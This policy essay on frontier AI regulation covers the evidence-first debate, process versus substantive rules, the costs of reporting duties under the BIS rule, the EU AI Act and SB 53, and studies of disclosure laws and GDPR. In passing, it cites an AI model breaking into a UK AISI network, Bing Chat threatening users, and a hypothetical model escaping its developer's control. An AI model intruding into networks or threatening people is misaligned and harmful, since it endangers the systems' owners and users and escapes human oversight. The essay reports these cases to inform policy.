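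Casper and colleagues quote several versions of the evidence-first view. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". Their standard applies only to policies that are hard to reverse or heavily restrictive, so it leaves room for reporting duties. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the same year, arguing that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, takes the most demanding position, since he would hold off on any change to the existing rules until the marginal risks of AI are understood.

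Waiting for evidence can also do harm. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, from Yoshua Bengio's international panel, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, a danger may arrive while society is unprepared, or when it is too late to prevent. The dilemma is worse for AI than for most products because AI's abilities can improve faster than governments can study them. GPT-6.2 Astra's break-in to UK AISI's Zero Energy network is one example.

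The dilemma is less severe if evidence includes modelling and historical comparison as well as observed harm, as the California report proposes. Engineers calculate what load a bridge can bear before traffic crosses it, and people accept those calculations as evidence. But engineers understand steel far better than anyone understands AI agents, so a simulated AI disaster depends much more on its assumptions. Such evidence can more easily justify a temporary control or further investigation than a permanent ban.

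### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a high bar for evidence can block the rules that would produce it. A developer's lawyers have reason to discourage staff from writing down dangers. The paper quotes legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible flaw may later help an opponent in court. Without a law requiring documentation, some evidence may never exist, and opponents of such a law can then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to pass it.

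The authors also think the existing evidence is biased towards harms that are familiar and easy to measure. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986, so its record of safe flights was weak evidence that the next one would be safe. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so researchers could not tell which technical choices were responsible.

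To break the circle, Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Knowing little about an ingredient can be a good reason to delay banning it, but it is also a reason to require the label. They propose 15 goals for process regulation, often called evidence-seeking policies, and check which were in force in seven jurisdictions in February 2025.

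| Goal | Fully in force, February 2025 | Partly in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A government AI institute | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | None |
| 2. Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea | None |
| 3. Basic facts about each model | EU | China, South Korea |
| 4. Developers' own risk assessments | EU, South Korea | China |
| 5. Independent risk assessments | None | China, EU, South Korea |
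| 6. Plans to reduce risks to society | EU | China, South Korea |
| 7. Monitoring reports after release | EU | None |
| 8. Descriptions of security measures | EU | China |
| 9. Records of computing power | None | EU |
| 10. Descriptions of shutdown procedures | None | EU |
| 11. Documents open to the authorities and, redacted, to the public | None | China, EU, South Korea |
| 12. Courts' power to compare developers' documents | None | None |
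| 13. Labels on AI-generated content | China | EU, South Korea |
| 14. Protection for whistleblowers | China, EU | None |
| 15. Incident reports | EU | None |

The EU had nine of the goals fully in force and five partly. China and South Korea each had three fully in force, and Canada, the UK and the United States had only their institutes. Brazil had none in force, though a bill there covered six at least in part.

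American states have since filled some of the gaps. California's SB 53 at least partly meets seven of the goals: basic facts about models, developers' own risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, descriptions of security, access to documents, whistleblower protection and incident reports. Illinois will add outside audits in 2028. Federal preemption could undo most of this progress.

The comparison records only whether a measure exists, so it can overstate how well a country is doing. In 2025 the US institute earned a full mark. The Associated Press reports that its successor, CAISI, now has no permanent leader and about one-eighth the budget of its British counterpart. An institute that has also stopped publishing may still inform officials privately, but it adds little to the evidence that Congress or the public can use.

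The distinction between process and substance is also less clear than the food example suggests. A duty to obtain an independent assessment could delay a release if few qualified assessors were available. Letting courts compare developers' documents would change who wins lawsuits, which is a substantive effect. Still, most of the 15 goals leave a developer free to build and sell what it likes, and for those the argument is strong, because it is odd to demand proof of danger before asking a company what it knows about the danger.

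Casper and colleagues also criticise the evidence-first camp's motives. They observe that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used similar language to delay regulation, and that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties they did not disclose in it. The article now mentions unlisted affiliations without naming them. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't refute the argument. The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests, because Bommasani and his co-authors also called for incident reporting and a registry. Casper and colleagues' more useful complaint is that the article left unclear how regulators should bring these about.

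Casper and colleagues respond directly to Sacks's worry that reporting will lead to controls. They accept that it can, but say this would happen because officials found the information persuasive, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from its own information. This assumes that officials act on the information and don't use the new machinery simply because it exists. The Fable 5 case suggests a different answer, since Anthropic faced an abrupt control even though it had no federal reporting duty. The lack of a reporting system may have left the company less protected, because neither side had an agreed record to point to.

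### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Bullock, the LawAI researcher who doubted the legal basis of the Fable 5 directive, extend this argument from information to legal powers. They want governments to avoid overregulation for now but prepare to regulate competently if it becomes necessary. They recommend reporting duties, protected channels for whistleblowers, information sharing between allies, government testing of models before release, standards for securing model weights, and legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute.

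Winter and Bullock propose preparation as an alternative to relying on the market or taking precautions. Under market incentives, companies have good reasons to avoid disasters that would ruin them, but weaker reasons to prevent harm to everybody else. Precaution may push development to countries with less oversight, and it gives little guidance about what to restrict when nobody knows which risks are real. Winter and Bullock think preparation avoids these problems because taxpayers bear most of the cost and developers face only "negligible burdens".

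The proposal rests on five assumptions: AI that transforms society may arrive within about ten years; its benefits will probably outweigh its risks; nobody knows how it will develop or how best to govern it; it will eventually require some governance; and governments take a long time to build the capacity to govern it. The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. If a government could hire testers and pass a good law within a month of discovering a danger, it would have little reason to prepare. The events of June 2026 support Winter and Bullock on this point. Officials who thought they faced an urgent threat used a poorly suited export law, then spent more than two weeks working out what they wanted from Anthropic.

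They are less convincing on burdens. Their list includes mandatory testing before release, which could delay a product. Flexible definitions would keep the law up to date but also let officials extend it to companies that Congress never meant to cover. Someone who distrusts the officials will see a power to regulate later as a threat, even if it imposes little burden today. Anthropic had more reason than most to feel that way, yet it asked for a power of this kind in its statement of 12 June. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

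### A worked example

A made-up example can show when testing should come before a control. Suppose a control costs 10 units and prevents all later harm. An uncontrolled dangerous model does 100 units of harm, 20 of them before test results are available. The test catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the government controls every flagged model.

If the government tests first, the average loss from a dangerous model is 51. The first 20 is unavoidable harm. There is a 70% chance that the test detects the danger and the government imposes the control, which is a loss of 10 and so adds 7 to the average. There is a 30% chance that the test misses the danger and the other 80 of harm follows, which adds 24. The average loss from a safe model is 1, because there is a 10% chance that the government imposes an unnecessary control.

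| Policy | Cost if 8% of models are dangerous | Cost if 30% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.08 × 100 = 8 | 0.30 × 100 = 30 |
| Control at once | 10 | 10 |
| Test first | (0.08 × 51) + (0.92 × 1) = 5 | (0.30 × 51) + (0.70 × 1) = 16 |

If 8% of models are dangerous, testing first is the cheapest policy. If 30% are, testing first costs more than imposing controls at once, because too much harm occurs before the test result and too many dangerous models pass. With these figures, doing nothing is cheapest below 2%, testing first between 2% and 18%, and imposing controls at once above 18%.

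A government can also impose a temporary control while it waits for the result. Suppose the test is perfect, and the control costs 2 before the result and 8 afterwards. The government controls every model immediately and lifts the control from those that the test clears. If 30% are dangerous, the expected loss is 2 + (0.30 × 8) = 4.4. Testing first would bring an expected loss of 0.30 × (20 + 8) = 8.4, where 20 is the early harm from a dangerous model. The temporary control is worth having whenever more than 10% of models are dangerous, because the expected early harm it prevents is then greater than its cost of 2.

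The result depends heavily on the quality of the test. With the original, imperfect test, imposing the control at once and lifting it from cleared models would cost 11.44 at 30%, more than the 10 for leaving it in place, because lifting it releases the dangerous models that the test missed. A temporary control also saves money only if officials lift it promptly. An official who fears blame for a disaster has little to gain from clearing a model quickly, and the developer bears most of the cost of the delay.

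The example omits a good deal:

- Testing costs nothing in it. Real tests require staff, computers and access to the model.
- The government knows what share of models is dangerous. In reality this is much of what people disagree about, and a government may have to estimate it from modelling and history before it has tested anything.
- The control always works. The Fable 5 directive could not stop anyone from using the other models that, according to Anthropic, found the same flaws.
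- Each decision stands alone. A test of one model can teach officials how to test the next, which makes testing more valuable than the sums suggest.
- Everyone agrees on the amount of harm. If an uncontrolled danger cost 1,000 instead of 100, with a fifth still falling early, testing first would cost about 37 even at 8%, and controlling at once would still cost 10.

The last omission is probably the most important. Some experts expect AI to cause harm on a scale that others consider fanciful. In this example, a tenfold disagreement about the size of the harm is enough to reverse the policy, even if both sides trust the same test and accept the same odds.

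### How much risk is acceptable

People who agree on every number can still choose differently. When 8% of models are dangerous, testing first has the lowest average loss, but it leaves a 2.4% chance (0.08 × 0.30) that the model is dangerous, the test misses it and the full 100 of harm follows. A government that wants the lowest average loss will test first, while one that finds a 2.4% chance of the worst outcome intolerable will accept a loss of 10 to avoid it. A better test could reduce the 2.4%, but governments would still have to decide how small a chance is acceptable.

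Anthropic and the administration disagreed in this way over Fable 5. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan relay, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic thought no developer could achieve this and aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive. More tests could measure how often a safeguard fails, but someone would still have to decide how often the public should have to tolerate failure. The government eventually accepted a filter that stops one technique in more than 99% of cases, but it did not publish the failure rate it would accept from the next company.

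The people who decide how much risk is acceptable may not be the ones who bear it. Withholding a model hurts its developer and customers, while a cyberattack can harm hospital patients who have never used AI. A developer may therefore sincerely accept a risk that those patients would reject. An official may also reject a risk that most people would accept, if voters blame officials for disasters but not for delayed products.

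Even a reassuring official finding can contain a choice about risk. In December the White House repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Specialists can estimate how soon someone might exploit such a discovery and how many systems it would affect, but their estimates can't determine whether the government should also act on a threat that is two years away, or on one that affects only a few banks.

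## What reporting costs a developer

Reporting takes developers' money and time and exposes their secrets, as the competitiveness objection claims, but how much depends on the kind of report. The main burdens are staff time, delay to a release, exposure of trade secrets, use of the reports in lawsuits or enforcement, and duplicate duties under several laws. For example, an incident report takes staff time and may help somebody sue, but it can't delay a release that has already happened.

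The entries in this table are rough judgements based on how existing laws and proposals work, not measurements.

| Kind of report | Staff time | Delay to release | Trade secrets | Lawsuits or enforcement | Duplicate duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Mostly in the first year | None | Low, if the law allows redactions | Some, if the company breaks its own rules | Low, since most laws want a similar document |
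| Document published with a model | Some for every release | Only if the document is late | Low, if the law allows redactions | Some, if it is misleading | Low |
| Incident report | Unpredictable | None | Low | High | High, since triggers and deadlines differ |
| Regular confidential report | Steady | None | High, if it leaks | Some | Moderate |
| Pre-release test | High | Yes, if the release has to wait | High | Low | Moderate |
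| External audit | High | None, unless release depends on passing | High | Some | High, if each state wants its own |

### Staff time and the 2024 rule

The most detailed official estimate of the staff time needed for reporting comes from a federal rule that the US government proposed but is not known to have finalized. Biden's 2023 executive order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing or planning to develop powerful models, and from owners of very large computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed in September to make the reports regular (Federal Register, 2024).

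A company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it was training a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify a complete one. A company that had stopped such work would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

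BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's work. BIS did not explain how it reached 5,000 or say how long companies had spent on the January survey, which would have been the obvious evidence.

Trade associations thought the estimate was much too low. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, told BIS that the estimate "vastly underestimates the time and resource intensity involved" and that quarterly reports would be "too heavy a burden". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and agreed, explaining that a company would need to coordinate the teams that run its computers, build its models, test them and forecast customers' demand, and the lawyers who support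 each team. This is persuasive, because getting five teams to agree on the wording of a government filing four times a year could easily take more than 333 hours.

But neither association offered a figure of its own, although the Chamber had just asked its members. The Chamber also said BIS expected no company to spend more than 333 hours. If the total of 5,000 hours is right, 333 is the lowest possible average, and if only five companies reported, they would average 1,000 hours each. Neither association asked BIS to abandon the reports. The Chamber wanted them once a year, and CCIA once or twice a year.

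The cost would be small for companies of this size even if the estimate were far too low. If an employee costs $400,000 a year and works 2,000 hours, 333 hours cost about $67,000. Ten times that amount would be 0.13% of a company's $500 million revenue.

Omaar (2024) made a different complaint in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that has criticised several AI regulations. She argued that a computing threshold might miss some high-performing models and could burden open-source projects. The first point is good, but the second is weaker at this threshold, because BIS described every company above it as "well-resourced" and volunteers can't usually afford 10²⁶ operations.

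The rule was still unfinished in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies. Trump revoked the 2023 order two months later, and no final rule is known to have followed. The revocation did not affect the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act of 1950, but BIS was no longer instructed to collect the reports. As a result, nobody found out whether BIS's estimate or the trade associations' was more accurate.

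### Where the 17% and €400,000 figures come from

Two figures for the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act appear far more often than the BIS estimate. One is that compliance adds 17% to the cost of AI, and the other is that it costs a smaller company up to €400,000. Both go back to a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote for the European Commission. The Commission published it in April 2021, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*.

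The Center for Data Innovation made the figures well known. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller announced the think tank's conclusion that the Act would also reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He put the cost to a typical small or medium-sized company with a "high-risk" system at up to €400,000.

CEPS objected that this misused its study. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) explains that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that assesses students, and that the full 17% applies only to a company that does not already meet any of the Act's requirements. The study assumed that 10% of all AI systems would be high-risk. If those systems also account for 10% of spending, the cost would be at most 1.7% of all spending on AI.

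The study estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for checking its own work, and €71,400 a year to maintain it. CEPS suspects that Mueller got the €400,000 figure by adding the highest set-up cost to one year's maintenance, which gives €401,400. A company that already has such a system would not pay most of this.

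CEPS was defending its own study, written for the Commission, which drafted the Act. It concedes that reasonable people could put the costs higher or lower, but it should know what the 17% was meant to cover. The Commission also rejected Mueller's figures, arguing that companies have to make their systems accurate and robust anyway to sell them. Mueller told Tech Monitor that if this were true, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". That is a good argument against a duty to make a product accurate, since a law that changes nothing has no benefit. It is weaker against a reporting duty, because a developer may already have test results that it doesn't share. Requiring it to report them would cost little and still give the government new information.

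Neither figure was about frontier developers, because the Commission's first draft did not cover general-purpose models. The figures also include the cost of changing how a company works, so they do not isolate the cost of reporting. Later accounts tend to omit these limits. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives both figures as the cost of complying with the Act for some systems and models, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) states that compliance could account for up to 17% of "the total expense of an AI system".

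Newer estimates are no more useful for frontier AI because they cover smaller organisations. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI website, puts the cost of the AI Act's technical standards at about €200,000 a year or more for such organisations. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, gives an initial cost of €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 workers and a high-risk product, and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. At €600,000, the company would pay €12,000 per worker, which could well stop it from launching the product. This is a serious argument about the AI Act, but a company of that size is very unlikely to be training a frontier model.

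### An estimate for general-purpose models

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what a draft clause on general-purpose models would cost their developers. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it budgeted €362,500 for five extra employees to test the model for three months, about €101,000 for outside testers, and €360,000 for documents and a quality management system. These costs totaled 1.34% of the investment needed to build the model. For a model a hundred times larger, the share fell to 0.07%.

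The Future Society is a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules than those under negotiation, and it calls its own calculations "back-of-the-envelope". It chose some cautious assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries. But it compared the costs with the full price of the developer's chips, which can be reused to train other models, and this makes the percentages look small. It put a year's pay for the people building the model at about €41 million. Compliance would cost 2% of that for the smaller model and 3.4% for the larger one.

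The €360,000 for documents and quality management includes the CEPS study's €330,000 figure, which was originally a guess about high-risk systems. The best-known high and low estimates therefore both include that guess.

### Why fixed costs hurt smaller developers

The burden of reporting depends on the size of the company. Suppose a developer needs 20 compliance staff at $400,000 each a year, for a total of $8 million.

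| Developer's yearly revenue | Compliance staff as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 8% |
| $500 million | 1.6% |
| $20 billion | 0.04% |

Twenty people work about 40,000 hours a year, eight times what BIS expected from the whole industry, so this estimate favors the critics. The cost is largely fixed because describing how a model was tested takes much the same work whether the model earns $50 million or $5 billion. Twenty people are 10% of the staff at a company with 200 employees but only 0.4% at one with 5,000. A large developer also already has lawyers and security staff, while a small one has to hire them or take engineers away from research.

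Legislators raised the revenue threshold for a large developer under SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In the cost calculation, this change exempts the companies for which compliance would cost between 1.6% and 8% of revenue, though they still have to report incidents and publish a shorter document with each model. Legislators also dropped compulsory audits, which had been due to start in 2030.

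Even so, the trade groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress were listed as opposing the amended bill. CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce were listed as opposing it unless legislators amended it further, though the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic supported the bill, which suggests that it could bear the cost. But its support is weak evidence about the cost to other companies, because a developer that already publishes most of the required documents has less extra work to do than rivals that don't.

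The sum overstates the cost of a law when companies would have done the work anyway. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the State Assembly, said the act largely copies commitments that big companies had already made voluntarily. If 15 of the 20 employees would have had the same jobs without the law, the law costs $2 million, or 0.4% of the company's $500 million revenue.

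The sum also leaves things out:

- The people who can answer a regulator's questions are often the researchers whom the company can least spare. An hour of their time may be worth much more to the company than their salary.
- Revenue is a poor measure of what a young company can afford. If it spends far more than it earns, compliance comes out of its investors' money and leaves less for chips.
- It counts only staff. A delayed release, a leaked secret or a lawsuit could each cost more than $8 million.

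### When reporting delays a release

Investors such as David Sacks worry mainly about delay, which most reporting duties don't cause. SB 53 lets a developer publish the required report on the day it releases the model. The 2024 rule would have required companies to answer questions from BIS, but they could have kept working without its approval. Delay is much more likely if an outsider has to test the finished model before release.

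Such a delay could cost a large developer far more than the paperwork, but a smaller developer less. Suppose a new model would add 10% to a developer's revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 30-day delay would cost about $164 million in sales, roughly 20 times as much as the 20 compliance staff. For a company with $500 million, the same delay would cost about $4 million, or half as much as the staff.

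These figures count lost sales rather than lost profits, and some customers would buy later. A developer can also avoid part of the delay by letting outsiders test an early version while it finishes the model. But the example shows why estimates based on salaries can mislead. The Future Society assumed that the extra testing of the largest models would last more than five months and counted only the testers' pay, about €644,000. If the $20 billion company had to hold its model back that long, it would lose nearly $900 million in sales.

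The cause of a delay is also hard to identify. A developer may postpone a release because its own tests went badly, because it is short of computing power, or because officials asked for more time. If outside testers find a real flaw and the company spends a month fixing it, the flaw caused the delay at least as much as the test did.

### What reports reveal to rivals

Reports can reveal information that competitors would pay for, such as how much computing power the next model will use. The 2024 rule covered much of this information. BIS called it "extremely sensitive" and promised to keep it confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the president decides that withholding the information would harm national defence.

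Both trade associations asked BIS to protect the reports further by exempting them from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. CCIA also objected to sending such material by email. The second complaint seems stronger, because a legal exemption would keep journalists and rivals from obtaining the reports through a request but would not stop hackers. If every leading developer described its defences to the same office, that office would become an attractive target for foreign spies.

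Other reports reveal much less. The few basic facts that SB 53 requires in an incident report are unlikely to help anyone build a competing model. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are also exempt from California's public records law. Officials must strongly consider trade secrets before they pass an incident report to another agency. Outside testers and auditors can learn more than these documents contain, because they may see the model or the company's systems.

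### Lawsuits and enforcement

Incident reports carry the greatest risk of becoming evidence against the company that wrote them. Fear of enforcement also appears in criticism of the RAISE Act. Before the governor signed the bill, Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to the "significant authority" the bill would give the state's executive agencies.

Some of this cost is intended. If a company is fined for hiding a dangerous incident, the law has worked, and the fine should not count against reporting the way wasted staff time does. The burdens that do count are those on honest companies, which may pay lawyers to go over every sentence, settle weak claims because a trial would be more expensive, or discourage engineers from recording doubts.

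SB 53 tries to limit these costs. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. It also caps the state's fines at $1 million per violation. It does not cap what a victim might claim in a separate lawsuit, so a developer's lawyers may worry more about what they have to write in a report than about the penalty for not filing it.

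### The same event under several laws

A developer that works worldwide has to report to several authorities at once. If a frontier model escaped its developer's control and somebody died, California would call for a report within 15 days of discovery, and the EU's Code of Practice would call for one within ten. New York's deadline will be 72 hours, but according to the governor's memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, that period begins when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that took two weeks to make that determination could therefore meet New York's deadline, which looks the strictest, but miss California's and the EU's.

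Filling in the extra forms is cheap. If each took 40 hours at $200 an hour, two more would cost $16,000. Deciding whether a less obvious event counts under each definition is harder, and a company has to do this even for events that turn out not to need reporting. It can handle differing deadlines by always meeting the shortest, and differing record-keeping rules by keeping everything for ten years, as the EU requires, instead of the five usual elsewhere. Differing definitions are harder to handle this way, because a company that reported everything under the broadest one would send many authorities reports they had not asked for.

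The laws also cover different models. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations and California's at 10²⁶. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, which found three models above California's threshold and about fifteen between the two. The true numbers may well be higher, because developers often keep their computing power secret. A company could therefore owe the EU a full set of documents for a model that California's law doesn't cover.

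American states have been reducing the differences between their laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes amendments made before the law took effect. Duplication is still a fair argument for a single federal standard, but not against reporting itself. A federal law could also add to state requirements instead of replacing them. A draft federal bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drew opposition from civil society and labour groups as well as industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

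### Costs that nobody has measured

Official analyses of state laws provide little evidence about developers' costs, because they estimate what a law will cost the government. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost the state's Justice Department about $2 million a year, including the cost of eight staff to receive reports, investigate and enforce the law. It didn't estimate how many people developers would need to write the reports.

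Frontier developers have no good public figure for any of the five costs. Staff time should be the easiest to measure, since SB 53 is already in force and companies could count the hours. They could also work out how long outside testing has delayed their releases, because CAISI has been testing leading American models for some time. A useful record would show when each model was otherwise ready, when the testers received it and when it came out.

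Losses from exposed secrets are harder to measure, because a developer may never learn that a rival used its report. The effects of legal caution may be the hardest to measure, because besides lawyers' bills they include warnings that engineers decided not to write down, which a company can't easily count.

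## Whether mandatory reporting has reduced innovation elsewhere

Nobody has measured whether reporting duties slow down frontier AI developers. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and very few companies train frontier models, so there may never be enough for a statistical comparison. The claim that reporting slows developers down therefore depends on evidence from other industries. Some of that evidence supports the claim, but mainly for small companies, or for reporting laws that also restrict what companies do.

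### Companies that had to publish their accounts

The closest support for the objection comes from *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019), which studies European companies that had to publish their finances. EU law requires limited liability companies to publish full accounts, including a report on their strategy and research, but lets each country exempt smaller private companies. Exempt companies typically publish only a short balance sheet.

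Publishing full accounts can help a company's rivals. If a small company earns unusually high profits from a new product, competitors can see that its market is worth entering, and they may learn from its research spending where to look for something to copy. Customers who notice a high profit margin can also demand a lower price. In a survey that Breuer and colleagues cite, 61% of European private companies worried about competitors reading their accounts, and 48% had downloaded a competitor's.

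Suppose a company could spend €10 million developing a product that would earn €5 million a year for three years if nobody else knew how profitable it was. The product would earn €15 million in total, so it would be worth developing. But if the company's published accounts attract a competitor who halves those earnings in the second and third years, the product earns €10 million and the company only breaks even. A company that expects this may not develop the product.

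Breuer and colleagues used a confidential official survey to compare innovation across industries in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018. Companies that publish full accounts are larger than those that don't, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. The researchers relied on differences in exemption thresholds, which vary between countries and affect some industries more than others. For example, a rule that exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees exempts fewer companies in an industry that needs many workers. They applied each country's thresholds to the same Europe-wide range of company sizes, so that a local boom that made companies larger would not distort the comparison.

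Breuer and colleagues found that requiring another 10% of an industry's companies to publish full accounts reduced the share of companies that innovate by 1.8 percentage points, or about 5% of the average share. The average company's spending on innovation fell by 16%, but the industry's total spending did not fall. The average gives a small company's percentage cut as much weight as a large company's, so it can fall while the total does not if many small companies cut back and a few large ones spend more. They found roughly this pattern when they separated companies by size.

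The survey counts anything new to the company as an innovation, even if others already sell it. The fall also appeared in products new to the whole market and in innovations that companies had developed themselves, while imitation did not fall significantly. This suggests that the losses included more than trivial innovations.

Germany provides a second test. It had the same law but barely enforced it until 2007, and only 5% to 10% of limited-liability companies complied. A reform then created a central register and escalating fines, which raised compliance above 90% and made the accounts of more than 900,000 companies public for the first time. The reform did not affect businesses whose owners have unlimited liability. Breuer and colleagues compared local markets where most companies had limited liability with markets where few did, before and after the reform.

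Innovation fell more in markets with more limited-liability companies, and this time total spending fell too. The effect was strongest in markets with only one or two companies, some of which stopped innovating. Profit margins and the share of sales from products new to the market also fell, as they would if rivals were using the accounts. The financial crisis began at about the same time and could have produced a similar pattern, but the affected companies reported less difficulty in financing innovation after the reform.

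These results measure the effect of publishing accounts, not preparing them, because exempt companies still had to prepare full accounts for their shareholders. Breuer and colleagues cite separate research suggesting that the cost of preparing accounts and complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounting, hurt innovation at smaller companies. They also cite two studies of EDGAR, the US government's online database of company filings, that appear to conflict. One found that companies whose accounts became easier to read cut their innovation spending and patenting, while the other found that the total number of patents in an industry rose. Both could be right if the companies that read the information gained more than the companies that revealed it lost.

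### French companies with 49 employees

A duty can also reduce innovation among companies it doesn't yet cover. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, studies French labour rules that apply once a company has 50 employees. The rules require, among other things, a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. A company with 49 employees that invents something popular may have to hire more people and take on these duties, so it has less reason to invent.

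Aghion and colleagues studied about 182,000 companies using data from 1994 to 2007. They found that larger companies were generally more likely to hold patents, but that the share with patents dropped among those with just under 50 employees. Other differences between companies could explain the drop, so the researchers also looked at exporters whose foreign markets grew for reasons outside their control. A 10% larger market generally led to about 1.1% more patents, but companies with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less than others.

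Aghion and colleagues then estimated the effect on the whole economy. Patenting rises with company size about 5% less steeply above the threshold than below it, a ratio of 0.949. In their model, under their preferred assumption about how research spending produces innovation, this ratio equals (1 − t)², where t is the burden of the rules expressed as a tax on profit. That makes t about 2.6%, which would reduce total innovation by 5.7% and cut annual economic growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%.

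The 5.7% is much less certain than the drop below the threshold. When the researchers varied the estimated tax to reflect statistical error, the middle half of their results ran from about 1% to 10%. They also found that the rules discouraged incremental patents but not more original ones. They argue that a company willing to cross the threshold wants an invention big enough to justify the extra cost.

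Research on other labour laws has produced different results. Aghion and colleagues cite work that links stronger protection against dismissal to more innovation, possibly because employees who can't easily be fired risk less by working on new ideas. Another study they cite found that employment protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation, the reverse of the French result. Labour regulation therefore has no single general effect that could be applied to AI.

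### The EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a more familiar example in technology. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) found that it reduced investment in new European technology companies relative to American ones. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, monthly deals also fell relative to the rest of the world within a year of enforcement.

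A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), looked at American investors in Europe. It used data from 2014 to 2019, covering nearly 100,000 deals according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank. Monthly EU deals led by US investors fell by about 21% relative to deals in American ventures, and the amount invested fell by about 13%, or more than $1.58 billion a year, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The decline was greatest for newer companies and those that relied on data.

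American companies are an imperfect comparison group because they may have received some of the money that left Europe. If an investor moves $10 million from Berlin to Boston, Europe loses $10 million, but the gap between European and American investment grows by $20 million. An estimate based on the gap would then overstate how much investment Europe lost. The gap may still be the more relevant figure for someone worried about Europe's position relative to America.

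The most dramatic results concern mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the rate of new ones by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much, so at least some of the missing apps would have found users. They estimated that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32%.

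A response from the University of Oxford (2022) suggests that Google's own policy explains the disappearances. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and then removed outdated ones on a large scale for the first time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had been removing old apps all along, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, much the same as before.

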